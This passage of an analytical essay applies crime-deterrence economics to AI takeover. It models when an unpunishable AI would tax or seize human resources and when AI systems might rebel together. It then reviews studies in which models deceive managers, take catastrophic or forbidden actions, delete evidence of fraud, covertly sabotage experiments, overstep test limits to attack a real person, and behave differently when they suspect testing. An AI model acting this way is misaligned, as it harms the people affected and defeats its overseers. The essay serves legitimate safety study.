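If systems with different aims acted together, they would have to share the prize, so each would need a higher chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If five systems split a prize of 100 equally, each would get 20. A system with a lawful return of 15 would then need a 75% chance of success, compared with 15% if it could take everything alone. The systems would also have to trust one another, hide their plans, and each prefer this coalition to one that included humans. Copies of one model that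 shared the same aims would have less to negotiate, since any copy's gain would serve the aims of all of them.

AI systems could also end human control without agreeing to do so beforehand. If one began a rebellion, others might join because its start had raised the chance of success, or because they expected humans to restrict every AI system if the rebellion failed. For example, a system that needs a 0.6 chance of success to rebel might raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 after seeing another system act, even though its lawful return and its own abilities had not changed.

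Before any system is nearly certain that a takeover would succeed, capable systems will probably still have reason to accept a deal for some time. Forethought notes that these could be earlier models, or the same model at an earlier stage of training, when it may suspect that an apparent chance to take over is only a test. They could reveal that their aims differ from their developers' and help with safety research in return for payment. Their help would be most useful if it led to later systems that would not want control even when they could easily take it.

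## Restraint when nobody can punish

If one side becomes strong enough, its victims can no longer punish it for anything. In the eighteenth century, Hume considered a permanent version of this situation in *Of Justice*. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate, however badly people treated them. He thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat them gently, but that people would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that humans wanted to take.

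Hume thought justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. People leave one another's possessions alone because they all gain from the arrangement. The strong would gain nothing from such an arrangement with creatures who could never inconvenience them. *Hume on Resentment* interprets him as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help to determine the conventions that give rise to duties of justice.

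The remaining restraint is kindness, which Hume knew was unreliable. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves so superior to American Indians that they threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

Self-interest might still restrain the stronger party when nobody can punish it. The restraint margin is then just L − G, the lawful return minus the illicit return. Taking everything now may leave less to take later, so the most violent option is not always the most profitable.

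### Thompson's zinc game

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI system far more capable than any human. The system gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the system must buy or steal it.

In Thompson's base case, humans can still punish theft, but they lose something by doing so. Suppose they would lose 50 if they did nothing about a theft. If recovering the stolen zinc and punishing the AI would bring their total loss to 30, they will do it. An AI that foresees this will trade, provided that trading is better for it than being punished. If punishing would bring their total loss to 70, humans do better to put up with the theft. Their threat is then not credible, so the AI steals, even if the penalty would ruin it.

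A more capable AI could make punishment more harmful to humans, for example by running a power grid that they would have to shut down to punish it. It could also keep each theft too small to be worth punishing. If humans lose 20 from a theft and would lose 30 by punishing it, they have no immediate reason to act, but they lose 200 over ten such thefts. A government that expected more thefts might punish the first one at a loss to discourage the rest. Thompson's base game has only one theft, so it leaves out this reason to punish.

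He then supposes that the AI can evade or undo any punishment, and looks for something else that could restrain it.

### Rivals to flee to

Several equally strong AI systems might each control a territory, with people able to move some of their zinc production between territories. If the local AI takes everything, people leave for good and it gets less in every later period. A patient AI would therefore "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

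The market protects people only if a rival takes less, and people who leave for that rival can't take a mine or a farm with them. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but he accepts that humans would have no escape if the AI systems colluded. Hume considered a similar alliance among men, who had enough force, if they stayed united, to deny women all property. He thought women could usually break up the alliance.

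### A ruler who means to stay

Thompson's next case removes the rivals and relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, but he fought bandits and defeated the army of the famous bandit White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why people would prefer a warlord who continually took from them to bandits who soon left.

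His answer was that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can get more over time by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to keep producing. Suppose a district produces 100 when untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A 20% tax brings in 16, a 50% tax brings in 25, and an 80% tax brings in only 16. The stationary bandit therefore chooses 50%. He will also build a road if each dollar spent adds at least two dollars to the district's income, since he collects half of the increase.

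Olson called this stake in the district's output an "encompassing interest". He compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. He meant the comparison to favour stationary bandits, although ranchers also raise cattle for slaughter.

### How patient the AI must be

In Thompson's version, a single AI rules humans who cannot leave. It can tax them, taking a share worth Y in every period. Or it can seize everything at once for a gain of X, after which humans have little reason to work and it gets only x in each later period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value it puts on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth

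Y / (1 − δ)

and seizing everything is worth

X + δx / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when Y ≥ (1 − δ)X + δx, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (X − Y) / (X − x)

Suppose seizing everything gives the AI X = 100 now and x = 10 in each later period, while taxing gives it Y = 40 in every period. Seizing then gains it 60 now but loses it 30 in each later period, so taxing is worth at least as much as seizing only if the discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110.

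Thompson expects a superintelligent system to pass this test easily. It has no natural lifespan and can keep backups, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

But a system that expects to exist for a long time may still want resources early, because it can invest them. If its resources grow by 50% per period, the extra 60 yields 30 in every later period, exactly what it loses by ruining the humans. If they grow any faster, it gains more by seizing everything, even if it cares about the distant future as much as the present.

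The figures also set X at little more than one period's output, whereas humans own buildings, machines and mines that took generations to accumulate. If seizing everything yielded 500, with Y and x unchanged, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.94 for the AI to prefer restraint. An AI that could earn more than about 6.5% per period on its investments would prefer to seize.

Insecurity has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the AI values the next period at 95% of this one but sees a 30% chance that a rival will displace it by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, just too low for it to prefer taxing. Olson noted that a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Rivals may give humans somewhere to flee, but they may also make each AI more inclined to take what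 it can before it loses control.

Thompson used the same reasoning to criticise proposals for AI systems that care only about the near future. A short horizon may make a system less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but he warns that if such a system were powerful anyway, it would acquire resources in particularly harmful ways.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions Olson's theory even for human rulers, because the theory treats a ruler as close to a profit-maximizer, and Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too. Olson himself thought autocrats harmed their subjects most by pursuing military power, prestige and more territory. An AI that wanted only one resource, such as zinc, might fit the theory better than Stalin did, but an AI that wanted to remove every possible threat to itself might not, since it could value safety more than tax revenue.

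Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power, for instance by fixing its tax rate, so that people would be willing to invest. This may be difficult, because in Olson's account an autocrat's promises are never fully credible. The autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them. People who expect confiscation build less, which reduces Y and makes confiscation more attractive.

### Payment in advance

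In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has no stake in future output. It has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims to the same zinc. Humans can still partly protect themselves by having little to steal.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which describes caravans in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. The caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, collected ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages far inland. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast with whatever they stole, so robbing a village was often cheaper than paying it.

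The villagers responded by keeping their stocks low and leaving the rubber in the forest until a caravan had paid for it. The caravans paid in goods such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which the villagers soon used up, so a caravan could take little back. It might then wait months or years for delivery, and in the meantime it had a reason to keep its debtors alive and stop other caravans from robbing them.

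In Thompson's model, humans likewise produce only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. Let E be the AI's gain from the trade once humans deliver the zinc, and I what it would get by ignoring humans and looking elsewhere. If β is its discount factor for the time it has to wait, it pays in advance when

β ≥ I / E

If E is 50 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.6. A more capable AI will usually have better alternatives, which raise I. If I rises to 45, β must be at least 0.9. If I rises above 50, the AI will not pay and will ignore the humans, who go on living at subsistence.

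Leeson's evidence also shows that credit did little to deter caravans that wanted slaves, because a village could leave rubber unharvested but could not make its people unavailable. These credit agreements rarely appear in historical sources for the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but appear often in those for the second half. Villages whose wealth was mainly in people and livestock demanded tribute from peaceful traders, which helped cover their losses to raiders.

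The corresponding risk with an AI is that it might want something humans can't withhold. Humans can refuse to mine zinc, but an AI that can do its own mining doesn't need their work. Humans can't withhold land or sunlight by refusing to work either.

Even when credit works, the weaker party may gain little from it. Leeson reasons that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would have had living at subsistence. But some villagers had so much cloth that they refused to sell or named prices a traveller couldn't afford.

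### When the AI can do the work itself

Thompson concludes that full confiscation happens only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. However, his cases also depend on humans continuing to produce something the AI could not get as cheaply without them.

This assumption enters the patience condition through x, the AI's return in each period after it has seized everything. Thompson expects x to be low because people with nothing left have little reason to work. But if the AI can run the mines and farms itself, it doesn't need their labor. The table keeps X at 100 and Y at 40.

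| Return after seizure, x | Lowest discount factor at which taxing is as good | Return on investment above which seizing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 50% per period |
| 25 | 0.80 | 25% per period |
| 35 | 0.92 | 8.3% per period |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0% |

At x = 40, the AI gets as much without the humans as it got by taxing them, and it also keeps the extra 60 from the first period, so no discount factor below 1 protects the humans.

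Greater capability need not lead to this result. If the AI gave humans better tools and X, Y and x all grew tenfold, the threshold would stay at 0.67, as with neutral growth. It would also be 0.67 if x rose to 40 and better tools raised the tax revenue to 60. Humans are in danger when x grows faster than Y, which seems likely if the AI's own workers improve faster than the people it taxes.

Thompson replies by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain if each concentrates on the work in which it gives up least, even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to mine 100 kilograms of zinc or produce 10 engineering designs, while a person can mine 1 kilogram in an hour or produce a thousandth of a design. For each kilogram mined, the AI gives up a tenth of a design and the person gives up only a thousandth. The AI therefore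 gains by producing designs and leaving the mining to the person.

This calculation leaves out the person's upkeep. The land and energy that feed and house her could run computers instead. If the resources for an hour of her upkeep could power the AI for 0.5% of an hour, the AI could mine half a kilogram with them, so she is worth keeping. If they could power it for 2% of an hour, it could mine 2 kilograms and would do better to replace her. She has a comparative advantage in mining in both cases.

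A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* made this objection in general terms. If AI workers could replace humans perfectly and needed fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to put the resources that sustain humans into producing more AI labour. The reply was that perfect replacement is a very big "if". That reply is strongest for work that people want other people to do, such as looking after children, and weaker for work such as mining, because an AI that needs zinc has no reason to care who mined it.

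*What about the horses* discusses the precedent of horses, which could still pull carts after engines arrived and must have kept a comparative advantage in something, though many were no longer worth their feed. According to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since risen to about 6.65 million. Another commenter attributes the rise to people who enjoy riding.

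The post itself raises a different objection, that comparative advantage can give a conqueror a reason to put people to work without giving him any reason to pay them. In the economist David Ricardo's classic example, Portugal needs 170 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and England needs 220, but both gain if each country specializes. Either country could also refuse to trade. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would get only what he chose to give them. Thompson's argument survives this objection because he uses comparative advantage only to explain why there would be something to tax. The cost of upkeep is a more serious problem for him.

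Research on wages gives some idea of when people might stop producing enough to cover their upkeep. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If the computing power that could replace a shop assistant for a day would earn $200 elsewhere, she can earn about $200 a day. If computing becomes so plentiful that the same amount earns $5, her wage won't cover food and rent. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* warns of this second outcome.

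Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo also sees a more hopeful possibility, that computing power might go to problems such as fusion energy and asteroid defence, and much of today's work might never be worth automating. This is close to Thompson's suggestion that a superintelligent system would have better things to do than make zinc. Both ideas depend on computing power staying scarce enough that the AI doesn't have plenty left over for ordinary work.

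The change could also come suddenly. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI workers' skill at individual tasks stays fixed while their ability to coordinate improves from 0.80 to 1.04, on a scale where one of the model's human coordinators scores 0.97. At about 0.85, when the AI is still worse at coordinating than the human, production by AI alone becomes cheaper than production by humans alone at the lowest wage the humans would accept.

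All of these models assume that people own their labour and can refuse a bad offer. People may have neither protection under an AI that nobody can punish, and if the AI stops profiting from their work, it might not let them go on living as before. Olson observed that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer one another or keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI might likewise have no reason to rule people who produced almost nothing for it. Whether it left them alone would then depend on whether it had a use for their land.

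### What the humans get

The patience condition compares two ways of stealing, taxing and seizing. In Thompson's model, taxing always earns the AI more than honest trade, so an AI that nobody can punish and that has a stake in future output never trades. Here the legitimate return, L, is what the AI gets from honest trade, and the illicit return, G, is what it gets from taxing or seizing, whichever is better for it. The restraint margin is negative in both cases, and patience only determines whether the AI prefers to tax or seize. The margin would become positive only if paying people made them so much more productive that the AI got more from trade than from tax. For example, if the AI cleared 45 per period by trading and 40 by taxing, it would have a selfish reason to pay them.

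Heavier exploitation also gives the AI less reason to confiscate. With X at 100 and x at 10, a sustainable tax of 20 per period protects humans only if the AI's discount factor is at least 0.89. If the AI can find a way to take 70 per period without reducing output, a discount factor of 0.33 is enough.

Thompson accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery. A patient AI would be a "rational slave-owner", he writes, and would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over time. He argues that self-interest would stop it from being gratuitously cruel, since torture reduces output. But self-interest would also give it a reason to use any cruelty that raised output, which might include threats or constant surveillance.

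He also considers an AI that wants nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. Humans might pay it to stop, and he argues that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But greater harm would not give humans more to offer, and an AI that is immune to punishment could take the payment and keep polluting.

Self-interest also protects people unequally. A patient ruler has a reason to feed and educate a child who will pay taxes for forty years, but no such reason to feed someone too old or ill to work again. Hume's "laws of humanity" would protect both, but only if the ruler cared about those laws.

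## Whether people and AI systems act on the comparison

The restraint margin shows which course has the higher expected return, but an agent may still take the other one. It may misjudge the returns or sanctions, act before considering them, or turn down a profitable offence because it dislikes the act itself. Economists and criminologists have studied this in people for decades, while the evidence on AI systems covers only a few years and is harder to interpret.

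### Certainty and severity

Becker's formula weights the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty about equally, but offenders seem to respond more to the chance.

After terrorists bombed London in July 2005, the police sent extra officers to the centre of the city for six weeks. Crime had not prompted the deployment, which avoids a common problem in measuring how police affect crime, that places with more crime hire more police. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2011) found that police activity in central London rose by about a third. Crime there fell compared with outer London, then rose again when the officers left. Draca, Machin and Witt estimated that 10% more police activity reduces crime by 3 to 4%.

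In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2017) used Florida felony arrest records to test whether more severe sentences deter crime. Florida courts start to treat offenders as adults at 18, so the expected sentence rises sharply on that birthday, when little else about a person changes. Offending fell by only about 2%, and the data rule out a fall of 11% or more. They calculated that sentences 10% longer would reduce young people's offending by at most 1.3%.

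These figures aren't exactly comparable, because the London study covers all ages and 10% more policing may not raise the chance of punishment by 10%. If it raises that chance by less, offenders respond to the chance of punishment even more strongly than the London figure suggests.

Impatience helps explain the difference. Suppose an offender cares about each future year 70% as much as the year before. Ten years in prison then feels like 3.24 years served immediately, and twenty years feels like 3.33. Doubling the sentence therefore raises the expected sanction by about 3%, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles it, however impatient the offender is.

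### Impulse, misjudged risk and inhibition

Some offenders barely consider the consequences. A Chicago programme called Becoming a Man teaches teenage boys from poor neighbourhoods to slow down and question their first reaction to a tense situation. It doesn't raise their wages or make arrest more likely. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports randomized trials in which the programme cut participants' arrests by 28 to 35% while it ran, and their arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50%. None of the four terms in the margin had obviously changed, so the boys probably acted on impulse less often.

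Others consider the consequences but misjudge the risk. Lochner found in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (2007) that young American men's beliefs about their chance of arrest varied widely and hardly responded to news of other people's arrests. The men did respond to their own experience, and those who offended without being arrested lowered their estimates. Offenders who escape arrest will therefore come to feel safe, whether they were skilled or only lucky.

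Inhibition, the aversion to the harmful act itself, can stop people even when nobody could catch them. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had people roll a die in private, where no one could detect or punish a lie, and paid them according to the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. A fair die lands on six about 17% of the time, but only a little over 6% of participants reported a six, which implies that about 39% were honest.

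People can show more restraint when they have more to gain by stealing. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff tried to contact the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72%. The rate rose even though more money in the wallet raises the illicit return, G, and so reduces the restraint margin. Keeping a fuller wallet seems to feel more like theft. These sums were small, so the results don't show what people would do for a million dollars.

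### Early tests of AI systems under pressure

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) reports the first well-known experiment of this kind on an AI system. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated stock portfolio at a struggling firm, then had a colleague pass it a tip about a secret merger. The scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 traded on the tip about three-quarters of the time, and usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or described a higher chance of being caught, as Becker's model would predict.

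In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with 12 models in which the agent could take a catastrophic action, such as launching a nuclear strike to achieve its country's aims. Most models sometimes did so, at rates from 13% to 99%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did in the war scenarios. Among models not trained to reason at length, better reasoners took the catastrophic option less often. The newer models that were trained to do so took it unusually often, and lying about the act afterwards became more common as reasoning ability rose.

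In follow-up tests, GPT-4o chose the catastrophic option more often when that option was more likely to achieve the goal and when the agent kept suffering setbacks, and less often when the option would do more harm. The importance of the task made no clear difference. The rate of deception rose from 15.3% to 72.0% as the consequences of admitting the act grew worse, much as harsher penalties make human offenders hide more. But the penalties, such as a blockade or nuclear retaliation, fell on the agent's country rather than the model, so the model was not protecting itself in any obvious way.

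Telling GPT-4o that it needed permission before taking the catastrophic option had a much larger effect than any of these changes. Xu and colleagues found that, with this instruction, it took that option in fewer than 2% of simulations in every scenario, even though the gain and the penalty were the same. The remaining cases still matter, because an agent that launches a nuclear strike without permission even once in a thousand attempts is unusable.

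### Performance targets

Many working AI agents will have targets to meet. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule would help an agent hit its performance target. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the agent's instructions demand the result and one in which they only create an incentive to achieve it.

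Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.5 broke the rules least often, in 1.3% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview most often, in 71.4%. Both were among the most capable models in the test. Nine models broke the rules in 30% to 50% of cases. Models often recognized their own conduct as unethical when the researchers showed it to them separately.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a safe tool that keeps failing and a forbidden one that would work, then adds pressure such as a deadline or a threatened loss. On average, models used the forbidden tool about a fifth of the time without added pressure and nearly half the time with it.

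When a safe tool fails, the legitimate return, L, falls to almost nothing. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) see the same situation in real incidents involving AI agents. They compare it to the sociologist Robert Merton's account of crime, in which people who have a strongly emphasized goal and no permitted way to reach it tend to find their own way. They recommend giving agents achievable goals and an approved way to stop. An agent that can report failure without penalty has a better lawful option than one that must succeed. The study examined incidents that companies had chosen to disclose, so it can't show how often blocked agents break rules.

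### Changing one factor at a time

These tests change several things together, or test one model closely. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. In one workplace, an AI assistant decides which messages a chief executive should see and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

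Two of the 12 features correspond closely to terms in the margin. Whether the forbidden act would achieve anything affects G, and whether a human would review what the model did affects p. If the models were weighing gains against risks, both features should have had large effects, but the effects were small and often opposite to the predicted direction.

The models' instructions mattered much more. Three changes had large effects: giving a model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and explicitly discouraging conduct that people would disapprove of. A stated goal or a conflict increased rule-breaking in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect.

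More capable models were neither more nor less responsive to the strategic features as a group. They tended to respond more to conflicts between goals, although this varied a lot between models. For recent Claude models, some of the increase came from asking the user for clarification before sending an urgent email. This counted as failing to send the email, but it may have been sensible.

This is the best evidence so far against treating AI systems as Becker's offenders, but it has weaknesses. The scenarios often mentioned only briefly whether an act would work, while they described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs, so some models may have overlooked this detail. The researchers also had to adjust the scenarios to get models to misbehave at all, which makes the scenarios less like ordinary work. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now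 several generations old.

### Serving a company that hides a crime

An AI system can also break the law with nothing to gain from it. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, that their main goal was the firm's profitability and that they should obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and gone to meet the chief executive. The employee then asked a colleague for help, saying he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive then ordered the AI to delete the employee's messages.

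Each model faced the scenario ten times. In 105 of the 160 runs the model deleted evidence, and in 85 of those it first wrote out reasoning that acknowledged the fraud or violence. Seven models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

How a developer trained its models seems to have mattered more than how capable they were. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 complied ten times out of ten and GPT-5.2 never did, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied nine times, almost as often as the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied every time.

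No model received a share of the profits or faced a penalty for refusing. The restraint margin can describe these results only if obeying the chief executive counts as a gain to the model, and then it explains very little. Small changes in wording also affected whether models complied. During the design of the test, GPT-4.1 refused when the chief executive openly mentioned murder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the employee no longer said he was bleeding. This could mean that the models respond more to familiar signs of crime than to the crime itself, although removing those signs also weakens the evidence of a crime.

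Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tried to distinguish models that miss a harm from models that see it and continue. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failed startup mislead investors about a $35,000 payment to himself. It had read the record of the payment and a lawyer's instruction not to contact the investors yet, but it never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it noticed the problem at the start and refused to send the notice to investors. In a third, it went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors. The incentives were the same each time, so the difference probably came from what the model noticed and when.

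In another of their simulations, a model's behaviour looks more like calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. It reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective. It intervened covertly in similar ways in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other 11 models never did so, though many intervened without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they searched for scenarios in which particular models would misbehave.

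### An attack on a real person

An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence of what a model would do to real people, which simulations do not establish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left the internet connected and switched off some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

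In October the institute published its analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the task from just before the attack, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

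As the facts accumulated, Mythos 5 answered questions about them more accurately. With about four facts, it usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

The institute then tested eight models on 100 other simulated security tasks, each of which gave the model a chance to attack an outsider.

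| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Usual reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
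| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack. The institute thinks this may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and why the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model in the table.

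Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, so greater capability does not have to mean more attacks. It is less clear that their motives improved, because they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. In a simulated replica of a separate incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm substantially less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

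The test may overstate the danger if a model attacks a target it thinks is imaginary but would spare a real person, and understate it if the model behaves unusually well because it thinks someone is judging its conduct. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which makes its 32% result especially hard to interpret. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task. Researchers also can't dismiss such attacks as play-acting, because in the Mythos 5 incident the model called its target simulated when the target was a real person.

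### Weighing, habit and misreading

One explanation for these findings is that models weigh what they could gain by breaking the rules against what they could lose. GPT-4's response to the risk of being caught and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasons for secrecy both fit this explanation. If it is right, developers can improve a model's conduct by paying it, monitoring it more closely or limiting what it can take, and each of Carlsmith's four attitudes gives them something to adjust. But such a model would break the rules as soon as it expected to do better by breaking them, so its good behaviour today would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it became more capable.

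A second explanation is habit. Training may teach a model to finish the task, obey the person in charge and refuse requests that resemble familiar kinds of harm, without teaching it to compare outcomes. This fits the findings that instructions had a strong effect, that human review had a weak one, and that some models destroyed evidence for no reward. Promising such a model money or threatening to shut it down would have little effect on its behavior, but better training and clearer instructions could change it a lot.

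Like human inhibition, a habit of restraint can also hold when punishment is impossible, but it may not extend to unfamiliar situations. The institute suspects that Mythos 5's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would explain why the model could call an attack harmful and then carry it out. Training can also produce the wrong habit, as when Google's accidental penalty made a model's shortcuts less visible but no less common.

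The remaining explanation is that the model misreads the situation. A penalty for attacking real people can't deter a model that believes its target is imaginary, just as a punishment the bookkeeper has never heard of can't deter her. Better information should correct an innocent mistake, but that did not happen with Mythos 5. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking he was not. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

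Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments from all the models they analysed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. This is a plausible guess, as they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If it is right, the misreading came partly from habit, and the most reliable remedy is to prevent the model from reaching outsiders, whatever it believes about them.

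An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing only the chance of being caught and measuring whether behaviour changes. Suspicion of being tested can distort this experiment too, because the model may not believe the chance that researchers state. Suppose a scenario gives a 5% chance of discovery, but the model assigns an 80% chance to the scenario being a test whose graders see everything. Its overall estimate of the chance of discovery is then 81%. If the researchers raise the stated chance to 50%, that estimate rises only to 90%. A model that weighed every risk carefully would hardly change its behaviour, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it ignored the risk of being caught.
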